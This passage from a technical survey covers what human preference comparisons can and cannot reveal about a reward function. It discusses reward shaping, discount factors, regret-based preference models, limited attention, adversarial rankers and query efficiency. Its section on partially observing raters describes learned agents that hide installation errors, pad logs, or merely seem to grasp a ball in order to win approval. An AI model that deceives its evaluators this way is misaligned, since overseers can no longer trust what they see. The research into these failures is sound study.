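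*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* measures how harmful an error in a learned reward can be using distances called STARC metrics. These remove shaping and redistribution and bring every reward to a common scale before measuring the difference. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because a reward and a hundred times that reward look far apart but order all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative look close but order them in opposite ways. If the true and learned rewards are a distance $d$ apart, and an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward scores at least as highly, the switch can reduce the true reward by at most a constant times $d$, as a share of the true gap between the best and worst policies.

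Bradley–Terry choices between whole trajectories leave the reward ambiguous only up to shaping and changes on unreachable transitions, which don't affect what an agent should do if it stays in the same environment. Other kinds of comparison can leave ambiguity that changes the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proves this for three situations in which a person ranks segments by summed reward.

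### A gamble that rankings cannot settle

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that yields +11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth $0.5 \times 11 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0.5$ on average, so the agent should take it. If a win were worth 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last for any positive value of the win, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from these comparisons, however many it collects.

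The agent can lose much more than half a point from this mistake. If a win is worth 1 point but the fit assigns it 100, the agent will gamble and lose 4.5 points per attempt on average.

The person ranks outcomes, but the agent has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Asking the person whether they prefer the gamble or the safe action would show whether a win is worth more than 10. This is a choice between lotteries, and data of this kind determines a reward up to shaping and scaling. Rankings from a judge who compares decisions by quality, as in the regret model of a later section, would also show the answer.

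Knox and colleagues give a second example, without randomness. Suppose a robot can finish a run with either one bad step worth −10 or two milder steps worth −4 each. The milder route is better, at −8. If the milder steps were worth −6 each, that route would total −12 and the single bad step would be better. A flawless judge of one-step clips prefers a mild step to the bad one in both cases. Two-step clips would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length by making the milder route one step longer than the clips.

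### A constant that makes the robot avoid its goal

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal, so it does best by arriving quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns each −1 into +1. Like any constant shift, this doesn't change the person's choices between clips of equal length, whether or not the person makes errors. But it does reverse the robot's best behaviour. A five-step trip to the goal goes from −5 to +5 and a fifty-step trip from −50 to +50, so the robot now does best by never arriving.

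Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change what the agent should do if every run lasts the same number of steps, because all returns then change by the same amount. It also makes no difference if runs never end and $\gamma < 1$, because the constant is then a form of potential shaping. If every state has potential $k$, shaping adds $\gamma k - k = (\gamma - 1)k$ to every step, so a suitable $k$ gives any constant.

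Adding a constant to every step is no longer equivalent to potential shaping when runs can end, because terminal states must have zero potential. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and we want to add 2 to every step. The potential then has to be −20 everywhere except in the terminal state, so the shaping term for the final step is $0 - (-20) = 20$, the discounted value of receiving 2 at every step forever. A plain constant adds only 2 to the final step, so by finishing, the robot gives up the 2s it would have received by continuing.

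Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing all variable-length runs, because the end of a run reveals information about the task. In their simulated robot tasks, for example, a fall normally ends the run, and they replaced this with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Because of the constant, ending runs early can strongly affect behavior. If falling ends the run and the learned reward happens to be positive everywhere, an agent will try to stay upright even if no rater ever preferred that, and if the reward happens to be negative everywhere, it will try to fall.

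Knox and colleagues report that, in grid worlds where runs could end early, rewards fitted on the assumption that preferences depend on summed reward performed catastrophically poorly without a fix, on both synthetic and human preferences. Their fix is to treat a finished run as if it stayed in its final state with a reward of 0. Suppose one clip shows two moves and then a step of resting at the goal, while another shows three moves. At −1 per move, the clips total −2 and −3, so the person prefers the first. At +1 per move, they would total 2 and 3, and the person would prefer the second. With the fix, the data can distinguish the two rewards because the constant added to each move is not added to rest.

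This only helps if the data contain enough clips that run past the end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later warned in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that even with such clips, the learned reward often has an arbitrary bias towards ending runs or prolonging them. For tasks without chance or discounting, they propose detecting the bias by finding the loop (a path that returns to its starting state) with the highest total learned reward. If that total is positive, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop and will never finish, but if it is negative, the agent will finish.

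This idea was tested in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic preferences from the regret model. One agent planned ahead with the learned scores as its rewards, and another took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's score and whether the truly optimal behaviour was to finish predicted which agent did better.

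### A discount factor that short clips cannot reveal

The robot's original rewards were −1 for entering the corridor, 8 for going from there to the office, and 2 for taking the lift. The only reward in a one-step clip comes at the start, where it is multiplied by $\gamma^0 = 1$, so choices between such clips are the same for every discount factor $\gamma$. But the best route depends on $\gamma$, because the corridor is worth $-1 + 8\gamma$ and the lift is worth 2. The robot should take the corridor if $\gamma$ is above 3/8 and the lift if it is below, so knowing all three rewards exactly isn't enough to choose the route.

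Language-model fine-tuning often uses one-step segments, with a prompt as the state and a complete response as the action. Knox and colleagues point out that the methods behind ChatGPT and Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, treated every turn of a conversation as a separate task. This amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. The developers did not explain that choice, and the preference data could neither support nor contradict it. The choice makes no difference when a conversation has only one turn. In a longer conversation, a clarifying question might score low but lead to a much better answer on the next turn, and a system with $\gamma = 0$ does not count that benefit.

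Two-step clips can reveal the discount factor $\gamma$. If replacing one transition with another in the first step of a clip changes the log-odds of a Bradley–Terry choice by 1, the same replacement in the second step changes them by $\gamma$. This assumes that people discount by a constant factor per step. Knox and colleagues note that research in psychology and economics has firmly established that people typically don't, so there may be no single $\gamma$ to find.

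The discount also has to stay the same between learning and use. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the shaped rewards of 1, −4 and −2 fit comparisons of whole trips as well as the original rewards do. If the robot later plans with $\gamma = 0.9$, the original rewards give the corridor a value of 6.2 and the lift a value of 2. The shaped rewards give the corridor −2.6 and the lift −2, so a robot using them wrongly takes the lift.

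For other shaped rewards, a much smaller change in the discount reverses which route is better. If we raise the corridor's potential from 12 to 200, the three rewards become 95, −192 and −2. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the corridor is still one point better than the lift, but at $\gamma = 0.51$ it is worth −2.92 and the lift is better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* proves that if data cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, they cannot guarantee the right policy under any other discount, however close, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This holds for every true reward, because each has a shaped version that fails in this way.

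### Why other theorems are more favourable

These failures are consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that Bradley–Terry choices between segments determine the reward of every possible transition, because the two sets of results start from different assumptions.

| Failure | Assumptions behind the failure | Why the theorem avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | The judge makes no errors | Bradley–Terry errors reveal the sizes of gaps |
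| Constant | Segments have equal length and runs can end at different times | Comparing one step with an empty segment fixes the zero point |
| Discount | Segments have one step and the discount is unknown | The discount is known |

Knox and colleagues also require a preference model to work for every environment and every segment length, so it fails with a single counterexample. That failure need not affect every task. For example, neither the gamble nor the constant affects a robot that never faces uncertainty and always runs for exactly 100 steps.

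Skalse and colleagues agree with Knox and colleagues that error-free comparisons are not sufficient for finding an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues reason that these comparisons give only ordinal information, and an agent facing chance needs more. The two groups disagree about how far errors in the comparisons can be relied on to supply the missing information. Knox and colleagues call it an undesirable crutch for an algorithm to rely on errors having one specific form.

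The gamble supports Knox and colleagues, though the number of answers matters more than the exact form of the errors. With even odds, the agent should gamble if a win is further above the safe outcome than a loss is below it. It can check this by seeing whether the person picks the win over the safe outcome more reliably than the safe outcome over the loss. This works for any model in which larger gaps produce fewer errors.

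With a win worth 11 and a loss worth −10, however, a Bradley–Terry judge with $\beta = 1$ chooses wrongly about once in 60,000 comparisons of the win with safety and once in 22,000 comparisons of safety with the loss. Unlimited data would settle the question, but nobody will collect enough answers about three outcomes to see these errors, so a realistic data set from this judge would look just like error-free data. A much less careful judge, with $\beta = 0.1$, would choose correctly 75.0% and 73.1% of the time, and a few thousand answers could separate those rates.

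### Using a reward in a new environment

Designers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Shaping and scaling remain harmless in the new environment if the discount stays the same, because they preserve preferences over all lotteries between trajectories from the same state. Redistribution may not be harmless, because it keeps an action's average reward the same only under the original environment's transition probabilities.

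Suppose the lift takes the robot to the office half the time and to the wrong floor half the time, and the run ends either way. The true reward is 4 for the office and 0 for the wrong floor, which averages 2. A reward of 0 for the office and 4 for the wrong floor also averages 2. If the stairs are worth 1, an expert should take the lift under either reward, so we can't distinguish the two rewards by watching experts. Then an engineer repairs the lift so it reaches the office 90% of the time. The lift is now worth 3.6 under the true reward and 0.4 under the other, so a robot with the wrong reward switches to the stairs.

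Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Let $x$ be the reward for the office and $y$ the reward for the wrong floor. In the old environment, the only constraint is $0.5x + 0.5y = 2$. For the repaired lift to seem worth $L$, we also need $0.9x + 0.1y = L$. These two equations have a solution for every $L$. For example, the lift seems worth −100 if $x = -125.5$ and $y = 129.5$.

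The general proof works the same way. Two different probability distributions over next states always give two independent equations, so some reward satisfies both. We can choose such a reward separately for each state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed. The learned reward can then give those actions any average reward in the new environment while fitting the old data perfectly.

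The theorem applies however small the change is, but a small change needs extreme rewards to have a large effect. If the repair only raised the lift's reliability from 50% to 51%, making it seem worth −100 would take a reward of −5,098 for the office and 5,102 for the wrong floor. If we knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the lift's apparent value after this repair would have to be between 1.84 and 2.16. Some knowledge of how large rewards can be would therefore protect against small changes, although not against large ones.

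Rankings avoid this problem better than demonstrations. The theorem covers any data that redistribution leaves unchanged, including the behaviour of optimal experts and of the standard models of imperfect ones. A person who compares trajectories sees where the lift went, and can say that arriving at the office is better than arriving at the wrong floor. Under Bradley–Terry, such comparisons rule out redistribution between outcomes that can occur. Demonstrations from several environments can also help, because a reward must then give the right average under several sets of odds.

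A reward learned from rankings can still fail in a new environment. If someone unlocks the archive that the robot could never enter, the robot will act there on whatever reward the fitting method happened to assign. Even with error-free rankings, an agent can also choose wrongly when only the odds change. Suppose a win in the earlier gamble is worth 12 but the fit returns 30. At even odds, the agent is right to gamble under both values. If the chance of winning falls to 40%, the gamble is worth −1.2 under the true reward and 6 under the learned one, so the agent keeps gambling when it should stop.

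The theorem also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. Many systems use a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so the lift gets a single number wherever it goes, and there is nothing to redistribute. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* confirms that the impossibility result no longer applies if both the true and the learned reward have this form. If the true reward does depend on the next state, the restriction hides the problem. A reward fitted to the expert's choices might correctly value the original lift at 2, but it would still value it at 2 if the lift broke down further and reached the office only 10% of the time. The lift would then be worth 0.4, and the robot would keep taking it when the stairs were better.

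## What if people do not rank trajectories by total reward?

The results so far assume that a person prefers the segment with more total reward, apart from random errors. Suppose a robot is five steps from an office and loses one point per step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the office, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so a judge who adds up rewards would choose between them at random, although most people would probably prefer the first. A learner that assumes people sum rewards can only explain this preference by giving steps towards the office a higher reward, when in fact every step has the same reward. What we can learn about a reward function from rankings therefore depends on how people rank.

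### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first (the earlier $Q(s,a)$). The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

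Each term is the expected return that the agent gave up by not taking the best action. If nothing is random and $\gamma = 1$, the values in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

The robot starts at a value of −5. Two steps towards the office bring it to a value of −3, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away bring it to −7, and the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret preference model puts regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return:

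$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

A person who follows this model chooses the steps towards the office 98% of the time.

If nothing is random, regret and summed reward give the same choices between complete runs from a common start, because the starting values are equal and the final values are zero. They can give different choices between clips that stop midway or start in different places.

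They also treat luck differently. In the gamble from the previous section, with a win worth 11, gambling has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a win worth 9, the two regrets swap. Rankings by regret therefore show whether the agent should gamble, even when the judge makes no errors.

### What regret identifies

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the set of optimal policies. The proof assumes only that the person chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked segments are exactly those with only optimal actions. Together, these segments identify the optimal actions in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses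 only those actions. Any reward function that reproduces the person's choices therefore has the same optimal policies as the true one.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the person's errors, on runs having equal length or on knowing the discount factor. It therefore avoids the three failures that Knox and colleagues found for summed reward.

Ranking trajectories by regret still leaves the reward function ambiguous. Potential shaping lowers $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ by the same amount, so it doesn't change regret. Redistributing reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average doesn't change regret either, because $Q^*$ depends only on the average. In the previous section's example of the unreliable lift, someone who judges by regret therefore gives the same rankings whichever floor earns the points. Like an expert's demonstrations, these rankings don't determine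 what the robot should do after the lift is repaired.

### The delivery-grid study

Knox and colleagues also compared the two models on rankings from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants watched a van on a 10 × 10 grid. It gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It usually lost a point or two on each move, depending on the road surface and any coins or roadblocks. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let participants drive the van first. Knox and colleagues therefore knew which reward participants were supposed to apply. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

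They first gave both models the true reward and measured how well each predicted answers it had not been fitted to. The average log loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the participants' actual answers. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and planned with them. When they fit each model to between 18 and 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored higher. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it did worse than random driving.

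This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip. But it comes from one small map and from people who had just learned the reward, so it is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody knows the best action.

To judge regret, people must be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less realistic where people have less expertise. They deliberately chose a task in which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out. Regret therefore did better even though the participants probably couldn't always recognise optimal behaviour, as it assumes they can.

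*SP3O* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes a model between summed reward and regret. It argues that people watching a segment can extrapolate to later states and actions without meeting all the regret model's requirements. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead defends the regret model for language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by comparing where it is likely to lead with the best available outcome.

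Another option is to change how people answer instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes training raters and redesigning the interface so that their choices follow whichever preference model the learning algorithm assumes.

### When goals mix with beliefs

A person who judges where a segment is heading relies on beliefs about the environment, which may be false. Suppose the robot is in a corridor, with the office five steps to the east and a dead end one step to the west. Clip A shows one step west and clip B shows two steps east. Someone who knows the building expects six more steps after A and three after B. If each step loses one point, A scores $-1 - 6 = -7$ and B scores $-2 - 3 = -5$, so this person prefers B. A visitor who believes that a door at the dead end opens into the office expects only one more step after A. The visitor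 therefore gives A a score of $-1 - 1 = -2$ and prefers it, even though both people want the robot to reach the office quickly.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* uses a similar example to criticise the regret model. If a learner's model correctly has no door, and the learner assumes the visitor knows there is none, it can explain the preference for A only by inferring a large reward at the dead end. The robot would then go to the dead end instead of the office.

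The paper's own preference model, mentioned earlier, scores segments by their bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of the future return and can be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together, then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and a correct map.

This works because clips that end in the same state have the same $V$, so any difference between their scores comes from the rewards. For example, a clip of two steps west and a clip of only the second step both end at the dead end. Their scores differ by the reward for the first step, which is −1 whatever the visitor believes about the door.

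The general theorem assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. Finally, it assumes that the long-run course of the imagined future doesn't depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce the person's ranking of all segments, then $r$ matches the person's goals, even if the imagined future is wrong.

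In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial judges had the same goal, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was faster when both clips in every pair ended in the same state.

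The paper also analyzes what happens when the learner assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether the learned reward is guaranteed to match the person's goals if the learner has unlimited data and a correct map.

| How the person judges | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
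| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes, in this environment | Yes, in this environment | Yes, in this environment |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three because it includes summed reward as the special case in which $V$ is zero everywhere. But it doesn't help if people judge decisions by regret and have the wrong map. If the visitor thinks stepping towards the dead end is the best move, they will assign that step zero regret, and all three learners will learn to favour it.

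The bottom row also shows how the comparison distribution can mislead a learner that assumes summed reward. Suppose one action earns 0 and its clip ends in a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and its clip ends in a state worth −1. The person prefers the first clip, which scores 1 to the second's −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner ranks the worse action higher.

### Raters who see only part of a trajectory

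People can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only some observations $o$ of a trajectory, such as a log file. The rater gives each trajectory $\tau$ that could have produced the log a probability $B(\tau \mid o)$, and compares logs by expected return:

$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau), \qquad P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o'))}}.$$

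The standard method of fitting a reward function assumes that the rater saw everything. If the rater saw only part of a trajectory, the fitted reward reflects how good the trajectory looked to them. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If a package doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have failed to install it and hidden the errors. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

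A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal under the standard fit but not under the true return must show at least one of these failures. The comparison is with a policy that is optimal under the true return but not under the fit.

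Knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would prevent some of these mistakes, but not all. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it did. Let $x$ be the return of an ordinary success and $y$ the return of a success with errors suppressed. If the learner infers from the rater's choices that this log has a value of 5, it knows only that $0.8x + 0.2y = 5$. The returns $x = 6$ and $y = 1$ fit, but so do $x = 4$ and $y = 9$, which would lead the agent to suppress errors.

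In general, adding $G'$ to the return leaves every choice probability unchanged if $G'$ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. Since the return must also come from a reward function, Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity, apart from an additive constant, is

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $B$ averages returns over the rater's beliefs, so $\ker B$ contains the changes in returns that average to zero. The map $\Gamma$ turns a reward function into returns, so $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the changes that some reward function can produce. In the example with the long logs, no reward function can produce a nonzero change that averages to zero, so the rater's choices determine the return up to a constant.

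In four simulated settings, the standard fit never led to the optimal policy, while a fit that included the rater's beliefs led to it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

Nobody has explicit probabilities for whole trajectories, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of features that the person thinks the trajectory has. In an experiment they recall, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute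 their approval to grasping.

For the delivery robot, the learner should therefore fit the weights to the parcels, minutes and wet metres that the rater believes each route involves. Suppose a rater sees only a map of each route and always assumes that the lobby has three metres of wet floor. If the learner knows this, it can infer the wet-floor weight from comparisons between equally long routes through and around the lobby, even on a day when the lobby is dry. If the rater assumes that every floor is dry, the learner can't infer the weight from any number of comparisons. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the learner knows the rater's beliefs and those beliefs vary enough across observations to span the combinations of features that can occur. This holds even if the beliefs are false.

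The learner doesn't need the rater's exact belief model. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

### Limited attention

A rater can miss an important difference between two options even when all the relevant information is on the screen. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. For example, one of two fluent answers may contain a subtle but serious error. Raters may split almost evenly in both cases, and Bradley–Terry treats both splits as evidence of a small gap in reward.

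In the paper's model, introduced earlier, the log-odds of a choice equal a default leaning plus attention times the reward gap. If raters choose one option over another 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

| Default leaning | Attention | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, raters usually choose the worse option, perhaps because it is longer. More answers wouldn't favour any row, so choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and default leanings. (A later section covers a related impossibility result for irrational agents.)

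If people have no default leanings, their choices at least show which option in each pair is better. If their attention is also the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

If raters' attention is constant and they have a fixed liking for some options, such as long answers, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the data perfectly while learning the sum of the reward and that liking. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the learned reward is right.

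Uneven attention can make the fit rank a worse option above a better one, even when raters favour the better option in every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare each pair 100 times. They find A hard to tell from the others, so A beats B and C 55 times each. They easily see that B is better than C, so B beats C 73 times. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry orders the options by total wins. B has $45 + 73 = 118$ wins and A has $55 + 55 = 110$, so the fit puts B first.

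We can detect this particular problem because, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Each one is a difference between two rewards. Here, the log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −0.2 for C over A, which add up to 1.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applies this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for one of two language models' answers. In 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, the part of the log-odds that no single reward can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time, so the misfit is probably real, though small. Attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce such loops.

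Extra data could separate some of the causes. If raters see each pair in both orders, averaging the log-odds cancels a bias towards the option on the left, but not one towards longer answers. The paper also uses data from a perceptual task to illustrate that response times and gaze can provide information that the choices don't. It is still unclear how much they would help when people judge long answers or trajectories.

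Raters may also split evenly because their objectives conflict. Suppose one drive is three points better than another for speed and three points worse for safety. The differences sum to zero, so Bradley–Terry treats the drives as equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* distinguishes such a conflict from a true tie by letting people answer "incomparable" as well as "equally good". Its model makes "incomparable" more likely as the differences on separate objectives spread apart. But with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for large differences gives a convex loss, so fitting may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

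### Rankers who may be working against the goal

With several rankers, the learner also has to work out whom to trust. One of them may have misread the instructions and consistently choose the worse trajectory. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the trust parameter $\alpha_k$, which can be negative, multiplies the reward gap for ranker $k$:

$$P_k(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}}.$$

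As explained earlier, reversing the signs of $R$ and every $\alpha_k$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. The rankings therefore cannot distinguish three honest rankers and one saboteur under reward $R$ from three saboteurs and one honest ranker under reward $-R$.

The paper proves that the data determine the reward up to an additive constant and a multiplier, which may be negative, if two conditions hold. First, comparisons by rankers with nonzero trust must connect all the trajectories. Second, chains of shared pairs must connect those rankers, and the two trajectories in each shared pair must have different rewards. The data then also determine the trust parameters, up to the matching change of scale.

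Without the second condition, each ranker could have a separate sign. If one person compares only A with B and another compares only B with C, the learner could reverse its trust in either person without affecting its trust in the other. If both people compare the same pair, their rankings at least show whether they agree.

The method starts with a reward of zero everywhere, and it trusts all rankers equally at first so that the majority decides the reward's sign. It found the correct sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable rankers and one adversarial one, but in none of the runs with one reliable ranker and three adversarial ones. When it started from a large random reward instead, it found the correct sign in 36% of runs with the reliable majority and 62.5% of runs with the adversarial majority.

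In these simulations, each ranker judged separate pairs, so the theorem's second condition didn't hold. A reward function with shared parameters linked the rankers, so each person's answers affected the predicted rewards of trajectories that others had judged.

When the theorem's conditions hold, one trustworthy fact from outside the data would settle the sign. If the designers know that delivering a parcel is better than dropping it down the stairs, they can reject the solution that gives dropping it the higher reward. Knowing that a particular ranker is honest would also work.

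### Rankers with different goals

Honest rankers may want different things. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of space but is for toys. People can reasonably disagree about where the banana should go, and a single reward fitted to all their answers may suit nobody. Myers and colleagues instead assume that each answer comes from one of $M$ reward functions, without knowing which one produced it or what share of the answers each function produces.

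Pairwise comparisons can fail to separate such a mixture. Suppose half the people in a population rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens in a second population where half rank them middle, bottom, top and the other half rank them top, bottom, middle. A robot looking for a compromise should choose the middle shelf for the first population and the bottom shelf for the second, because that is everyone's second choice. It can't learn which population it is serving from any number of pairwise comparisons, but it could from one person's full ranking.

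Errors that follow Bradley–Terry don't remove this ambiguity. If half the answers come from a reward $R$ and half from $-R$, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{R(A) - R(B)}} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every $R$. The data look exactly like those from people who don't care at all.

Longer rankings can separate the goals because they show which preferences occur together in one person. Myers and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model for each reward function and build on an earlier theorem about mixtures of such models. If people rank $K$ trajectories at a time, the proportions and the reward functions are generically identifiable, with each reward function determined up to a constant, when

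$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

"Generically" means that identification can fail at exceptional parameter values. The formula guarantees that rankings of six trajectories can separate two reward functions and rankings of eight can separate up to six. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter rankings may also work. The result also assumes that people's errors follow Plackett–Luce and that the number of reward functions is within the limit.

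## How many comparisons does it take to pin down a reward?

The identification results so far assume unlimited answers, but a person can only answer so many questions. How much the learner can infer about the reward from those answers depends mostly on how it picks its questions and how often the person makes mistakes.

### Each answer cuts the feasible set

Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \varphi(\tau)$, and the person never errs. If they prefer A to B, then $w \cdot d > 0$, where $d = \varphi(A) - \varphi(B)$. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, whose flat boundary passes through the origin at right angles to $d$. The feasible set is the overlap of the half-spaces from all the answers. Error-free answers can narrow down the direction of $w$ but not its scale.

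With two weights, the direction is an angle. Let every route of the delivery robot deliver one parcel, and suppose the designer already knows that delay and wet floor are both bad. Define $\theta$ by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{w_{\text{wet}}}{w_{\text{time}}},$$

so that $\theta$ is 0° if only delay matters and 90° if only wet floor does. To halve this range, the learner asks whether the person would rather lose a minute or cross a metre of wet floor, which puts the boundary at 45°. If they would rather cross the wet floor, the next question puts the boundary at 22.5° by comparing a metre of wet floor with 25 seconds of delay. Seven such answers reduce the range to $90°/2^7$, or about 0.7°. If the person's true rate is 50 seconds per metre, those answers place it between 49.2 and 50.5 seconds. If the designer didn't know the signs, the search would start from 360° and need two more answers.

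Random questions are much less efficient, because most of the later ones test angles that earlier answers have already ruled out. If the boundaries fall uniformly at random across the 90°, seven answers leave a range of 20° on average, and narrowing it to 0.7° takes about 254 answers.

### More features and imperfect answers

Each extra feature adds a dimension to search. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) considers $m$ non-negative weights that sum to 1, which leaves $m - 1$ of them free. Its algorithm runs a binary search along each free dimension and gets within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true weights after on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ error-free answers. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 72 questions are enough, eight for each of the nine free dimensions. Halving the error takes nine more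 questions, one per dimension.

Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, find a similar rate when a learner also has $m$ numerical ratings. With $n$ well-chosen comparisons in $d$ dimensions, the squared error of a linear fit falls roughly as $1/m + e^{-n/d}$. The learner needs relatively few comparisons to estimate the direction of the weight vector, but can estimate its scale only from the ratings.

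Learning is no longer exponentially fast when the person's answers are noisy. In the last of the seven questions above, the person compares a metre of wet floor with 50.5 seconds of delay, when their true rate is 50 seconds per metre. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of one point per minute, the gap in return is 0.008, so the person answers correctly 50.2% of the time. The learner would have to repeat this question more than 160,000 times for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability.

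In theory, longer routes would help. Comparing 100 metres of wet floor with about 84 minutes of delay tests the same angle but widens the gap to 0.8, so the person should choose correctly 69% of the time. However, the formula assumes that only the absolute gap matters, and a real person may find the longer routes just as hard to tell apart.

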